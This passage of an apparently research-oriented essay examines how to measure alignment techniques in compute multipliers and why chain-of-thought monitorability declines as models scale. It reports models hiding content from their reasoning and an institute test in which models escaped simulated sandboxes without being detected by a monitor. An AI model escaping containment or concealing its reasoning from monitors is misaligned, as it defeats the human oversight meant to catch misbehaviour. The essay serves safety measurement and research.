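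A technique can also save compute in training but require more when the model is used. In the monitorability example, the smaller model has a fifth of the parameters, so compute-optimal pretraining takes a twenty-fifth of the compute, saving about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But each answer takes 1.2 × 10¹⁴ more operations than the large model's would. The smaller model therefore uses less compute in total until it has given about 10 billion answers. After that, easier monitoring requires extra compute overall. This assumes that the developer hasn't already trained the large model. If it has, using the smaller one saves no training compute.

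### Why a safety gain doesn't cancel a capability loss

Suppose a technique has a safety multiplier of 10 and a capability multiplier of 0.9. Multiplying them to report a net gain of 9 would be meaningless, because the two figures come from different baseline curves, one for safety and one for capability.

A developer can't use a technique's safety gain to offset its capability loss. Training the treated model with a tenth of the compute might erase the safety gain, and it would make the capability loss far worse. The gains and losses also fall on different people. A customer who needs help with accounting doesn't benefit from a model's lack of virology knowledge, while the people it protects may never use the model. The same is true when a model refuses a question.

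The sizes of the multipliers also don't measure the relative importance of the safety and capability changes. If baseline safety barely improves with compute, a slight safety improvement can have a multiplier in the millions, while a capability multiplier of 0.9 could lose a company many of its customers. The ratio R, from the discussion of human feedback, doesn't measure relative importance either, because it rises when capability falls.

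Someone has to decide how much capability a given improvement in safety is worth. One practical approach is to set a minimum level of safety and choose the technique that reaches it with the lowest alignment tax. Measuring the tax in compute helps with choosing the technique, but setting the minimum requires a judgement about harm.

### Can the tax be negative?

If alignment makes a model more capable, its performance tax is negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should look for techniques with a negative tax, because companies would adopt them voluntarily. Its main example is RLHF, which every leading developer uses because customers prefer the results. It also cites Anthropic's 2022 finding that RLHF improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

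Another of the essay's examples is process supervision, which involves judging each step of a model's reasoning. If this makes models safer as well as better at maths, Davidson and colleagues' multiplier of about 8 on maths problems would mean a large negative tax.

Several readers objected in the essay's comments. One argued that RLHF has a negative tax only because it trains for helpfulness and harmlessness together. If developers told raters to reward only helpful answers, the model would probably be at least as capable. Checking whether an action is ethical also takes a little longer than checking only whether it will work, so some tax remains whenever the model runs. The authors replied that RLHF does much more than make a model refuse things, and that improving capability is part of how it works.

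This disagreement is largely about the baseline. Compared with a model that has only been pretrained, RLHF often has a negative tax, as InstructGPT's customers found. But few companies would sell a purely pretrained model as an assistant. Their realistic alternative is a model trained only to be helpful, and adding safety to that model probably has a small positive tax, which the evidence in the essay doesn't measure.

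Another commenter raised the opportunity cost. Suppose a developer can use the same compute for either an alignment technique with a capability multiplier of 1.2 or a different technique with a multiplier of 1.5. Choosing the alignment technique improves the model but leaves the developer with only 80% of the effective compute it could have had, so by this standard the tax is 20%. The authors replied that some alignment techniques may be the most efficient way to improve certain capabilities, which is possible but would have to be shown for each technique.

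A third objection is that even if alignment work makes today's models more useful on average, a dangerous advanced AI could still be easier to build than a safe one. The authors accepted this distinction. A negative tax measured on current models gives companies a reason to use a technique now, but it isn't evidence that the technique will be enough for much more capable systems.

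## Whether a technique keeps pace as models grow

Researchers usually test alignment techniques on models far smaller than the ones companies sell. A compute multiplier measured on a small model holds for a large one only if models trained with and without the technique improve with compute at the same rate. Even a slight difference in rate changes the multiplier considerably, because the largest training runs use thousands of times as much compute as most of the experiments.

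### How the multiplier changes with compute

Suppose that failures on a safety test fall as a power of training compute C, with no irreducible failures, and that the technique changes both the level of the curve and its exponent:

untreated: L = a·C^(−α)

treated: L = b·C^(−α′)

Let C′ be the compute at which an untreated model matches a treated model trained with C. Setting a·C′^(−α) equal to b·C^(−α′) gives

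C′ = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(α′/α)

Dividing by C gives the multiplier:

m(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(α′/α − 1)

The multiplier stays constant only if the two exponents are equal. If α is 0.05 and α′ is 0.055, each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by about 26%. If α′ is instead 0.045, each tenfold increase lowers it by about 21%. A multiplier of 5 at 10²⁰ FLOP would become about 20 at 10²⁶ FLOP with α′ at 0.055, and about 1.3 with α′ at 0.045.

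Exponents that differ by 10% are hard to tell apart in small experiments. If each exponent has a standard error of 0.002, the 95% range for the projected multiplier of 20 runs from about 4 to 100, even if the original figure of 5 is exact.

A multiplier can also grow when the technique does no more for large models than for small ones. Suppose untreated models fail 60% of the time at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 35% at 10²¹, with the failure rate falling toward a floor of 10% and the excess above that floor following a power law in compute with exponent 0.1. If a technique removes 5 percentage points of failures at every size, its multiplier is about 3 at 10¹⁸, 9 at 10²¹ and 160 at 10²⁴. At 10²⁸ the multiplier becomes infinite, because the treated model fails 10% of the time and no untreated model can match that. Researchers who report a growing multiplier should therefore report the failure rates too.

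### What the published trends imply

For techniques that remove knowledge, the desirable direction is reversed, and the slowdown grows with compute if treated models have the smaller exponent.

The table compares the trends for four techniques. The last column uses 10²⁶ FLOP as a round figure for today's largest training runs.

| Technique | Trend as models grow | Range of compute tested | Largest model's compute (FLOP) | Gap to 10²⁶ |
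|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token filtering | Slowdown grows | 870-fold | 4 × 10²⁰ | 260,000-fold |
| Modular pretraining (GRAM) | Gap between retained and removed knowledge widens | 10,000-fold | 3 × 10²¹ | 33,000-fold |
| Unlearning (RMU) | Fine-tuning that undoes it shrinks as a share of pretraining, faster than for filtering | 870-fold | 4 × 10²⁰ | 260,000-fold |
| Adversarial training (spam filter) | Defence compute shrinks as a share of pretraining | 340-fold | 5 × 10²¹ | 21,000-fold |

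How well filtering keeps pace depends on the measure. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that the slowdown from filtering grew with model size, but that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover the missing medical knowledge. An attacker may still need more compute in absolute terms. If fine-tuning's share of pretraining compute halves while pretraining compute rises tenfold, the attacker needs five times as much compute.

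The same study suggests that imperfect filters may remain useful. A poor classifier could still make an effective filter if the developer set it to delete more text and used more pretraining compute to make up for the harmless text lost. Larger filtered models also came closer to unfiltered ones at telling medical text from other text, which matters if a developer wants the model to refuse medical questions.

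In the modular pretraining experiments, Roland and colleagues held each sensitive domain at 1% of the general text at every model size. They saw similar trends for GRAM, ordinary filtering and LoRA, in which a developer trains small, removable add-ons on top of a filtered model. The improvement with scale therefore probably comes from keeping sensitive text away from the shared parameters rather than from anything specific to GRAM.

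The adversarial training trend describes only how much compute the training takes. It is unclear whether the multiplier rose or fell as models grew, because the robustness of undefended models varied erratically with size.

### From multipliers to years

If the compute used for frontier training runs grows g-fold each year, untreated models take t years to grow m-fold, where g^t = m. A technique with a constant multiplier is therefore worth

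t = ln(m)/ln(g) years

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that frontier pretraining compute was growing 4 to 5x a year, and its 2026 estimate for training compute is 5x a year. The table also shows what the same multipliers would be worth if growth slowed to 2x.

| Multiplier | Years at 5x growth | Years at 4x growth | Years at 2x growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
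| 100 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 7,000 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 12.8 |

A technique gives a longer lead when compute grows slowly, because scaling then takes longer to produce the same benefit. If better training methods also improve results on the safety test, g should be the growth rate of effective compute rather than raw compute, which makes the lead shorter.

When the exponents differ, the lead itself changes from year to year. If the multiplier is m₀ today and frontier compute keeps growing g-fold a year, the lead after t years is

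ln(m₀)/ln(g) + (α′/α − 1)·t

The second term does not depend on the growth rate. If α is 0.05 and α′ is 0.055, the lead grows by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, every year. If α′ is 0.045, the lead shrinks by the same amount each year, so a one-year lead disappears after ten years.

For a technique that removes knowledge, the same calculation gives a delay. Suppose a slowdown of 7,000x held for a frontier model today, although nobody has measured it in one. At 5x growth a year, the filtered model would be about 5.5 years behind untreated models on the forbidden subject. If untreated models were two years from a dangerous level, filtered models with the same exponent would reach it in 7.5 years. If their exponent were half that of untreated models, they would learn the subject at half the speed and take 15 years.

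This kind of filtering delays the danger. It would prevent the danger only if the filtered models stopped improving on the subject before they reached the dangerous level.

### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

People who say that a technique keeps pace with AI could mean any of three things:

- *Constant lead:* the treated model stays as far ahead of untreated models, measured in compute, as it is now.
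- *Constant safety:* the treated model fails no more often, or knows no more about a dangerous subject, than it does now.
- *Safety in proportion to harm:* the treated model fails less often as each failure becomes more harmful, so that expected harm doesn't rise.

A constant lead is useful for comparing techniques, but it is little reassurance if untreated models are getting more dangerous. A constant failure rate is enough for a product whose failures stay equally serious, such as a spam filter. An AI agent that can run a company's computers needs to fail less often than a chatbot, because its failures do more damage than bad advice.

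The last standard can be written in the same terms as the multiplier. Suppose that the harm from an average failure grows as C^η. Expected harm is the failure rate times the harm per failure, so it is proportional to

C^(η − α′)

Expected harm stays level or falls only if α′ is at least η. The untreated exponent α, which determines whether the lead holds, doesn't appear in the formula. The table shows three invented techniques, with α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, and gives all changes per tenfold increase in compute.

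| α′ | Multiplier | Failure rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | × 0.79 | −10% | +14% |
| 0.055 | × 1.26 | −12% | +11% |
| 0.11 | × 16 | −22% | −2% |

With the technique whose exponent is 0.055, the multiplier grows and models fail less often as compute increases, but expected harm still rises by 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. Between 10²⁰ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the failure rate would fall by about half, but each failure would do four times as much harm. Expected harm would stay level in this example only if a technique's multiplier grew in proportion to compute.

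Modular pretraining is a real example of a technique that keeps its advantage over the untreated baseline as models grow, even though absolute safety declines. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, larger models trained this way had more knowledge of the removed subjects than smaller ones, but they fell further behind the baseline.

Nobody seems to have measured η, and harm may not follow a power law. It could jump when a model goes from explaining nine of the ten steps needed to make a weapon, which may be of little use to an amateur, to explaining all ten, which may be catastrophic. A technique could then look adequate at every model size tested and fail at the next. Harm also depends on how many people use a model and what they let it do, and training compute determines neither.

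### How far the experiments are from the frontier

For every technique in the first table, the untested range is longer than the tested one on a logarithmic scale. The modular pretraining experiments come closest, with four tenfold increases tested and about four and a half untested. Roland and colleagues measured only loss, and didn't check whether their trends continue at frontier scale or in a commercial system. They also raise the possibility that a dangerous subject such as virology is too closely tied to ordinary biology for any method to remove one and keep the other.

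Research on algorithmic progress has a similar problem. Epoch AI's review describes a comparison in which a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Naively extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, while a power law through the two rounded figures gives about 14,000-fold. The review calls an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic and notes that the relationship between gains and scale might itself change at different scales.

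Before extrapolating, researchers can fit the curves without the largest model and check whether the fit predicts that model's multiplier. A failed prediction across one tenfold step would rule out a projection across five, but a successful one wouldn't be enough to justify it.

Researchers use a *time horizon* to measure how much a model can work out without writing down any steps. It is the time a person typically needs for tasks the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and found a horizon of about three minutes for models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

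OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then jumped well above that line. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The wider range is 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly everything in the test. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would have taken 2.3 to 3.7 years. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

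Part of the jump may come from a new design. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). A baseline curve drawn from ordinary transformers wouldn't have predicted the effect of this design.

### Visible reasoning, a safety property that capability erodes

The jump matters for safety because developers rely on reading a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down has less need to write anything a monitor could catch.

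OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning contains. Either could make monitoring harder. The first ability improved with some architecture changes and with lower *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

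The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, sees similar changes. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

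A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

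In another test, the institute told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer model that the institute calls DERWENT.

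The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos refused to try, which were 64% of the total, so Mythos escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test shows evidence of what the model can do when told to, but gives little evidence of how often it would try in ordinary use.

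These results don't form a baseline curve, because the models differ in much more than compute. If the results do reflect a decline with scale, no technique for protecting monitorability can have a multiplier above 1. A constant lead would then be a poor goal, because a treated model could keep its lead over untreated ones while both became impossible to monitor.

Training can also increase monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its written reasoning. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it improved undamaged models on three safety benchmarks. To keep pace as models grow, such a method has to flatten the decline in monitorability, because a one-time improvement only delays the point at which monitoring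 fails.

The direction of the trend can also depend on the stage of training. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' control over their chain of thought rose with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking. By November, its researchers had found that reinforcement learning could increase control. Guan and colleagues, however, report that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. A plot against pretraining compute alone would mix these effects.

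Developers can respond to declining monitorability by monitoring more. According to the safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes less incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI therefore added monitoring to all of Astra's external use of tools, which takes significant compute. This compute is mainly used at inference, so a multiplier in pretraining compute doesn't count it.

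### Pretraining compute as a weakening yardstick

According to a 2025 Epoch AI analysis, pretraining used to account for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute. Developers have since put much more compute into training models to reason at length, and at the time of the analysis that compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training starts at 10% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining grows 5x a year, the two use equal compute after about five months. Growth that fast has to slow once reasoning training takes up most of the budget.

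A little reasoning training can change a model more than a lot of extra pretraining. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the GPQA Diamond science test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, its likely starting point. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Two untreated models with almost the same pretraining compute can therefore have very different abilities, and so different scores on any safety test that depends on ability.

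The effect is large enough to show up in general measures of progress. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If pretraining compute grows 5x a year in both cases, a tenfold increase corresponds to about 20 points on the index for the frontier as a whole and about 9 for models without reasoning. A technique with a one-year lead in pretraining compute now has that lead over a frontier that is improving faster.

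Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, would also make a baseline curve badly wrong if researchers counted only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers should either leave distilled models out or count the teacher's compute as well. The same problem arises when a model trains on text written by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that text used compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget.

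A multiplier is still meaningful despite these problems, but only under specific conditions. Researchers can hold the reasoning training and inference budget fixed across the baseline models and vary only pretraining. They might then find, for example, a multiplier of 10 for models that write up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a different multiplier for models that answer immediately.

Safety gains could also be measured in a unit other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure for comparing models and setting shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator at the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity a better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come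 from using compute more efficiently. A safety gain could be stated as the drop in pretraining loss that an untreated model would need to match it. This would account for better data and algorithms as well as bigger training runs, provided that everyone measured loss on the same text.

Perplexity still doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improve over time about half as fast as the best ones (95% interval: 35 to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a safety gain stated in pretraining loss would go out of date about half as fast as capabilities advance.

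The better unit may depend on the property being measured. draganover finds that how well a model reasons without written steps correlates strongly with its perplexity, and asks every frontier developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has. Researchers could then use the next model's pretraining loss to estimate how much harder it will be to monitor, before it is trained to reason.
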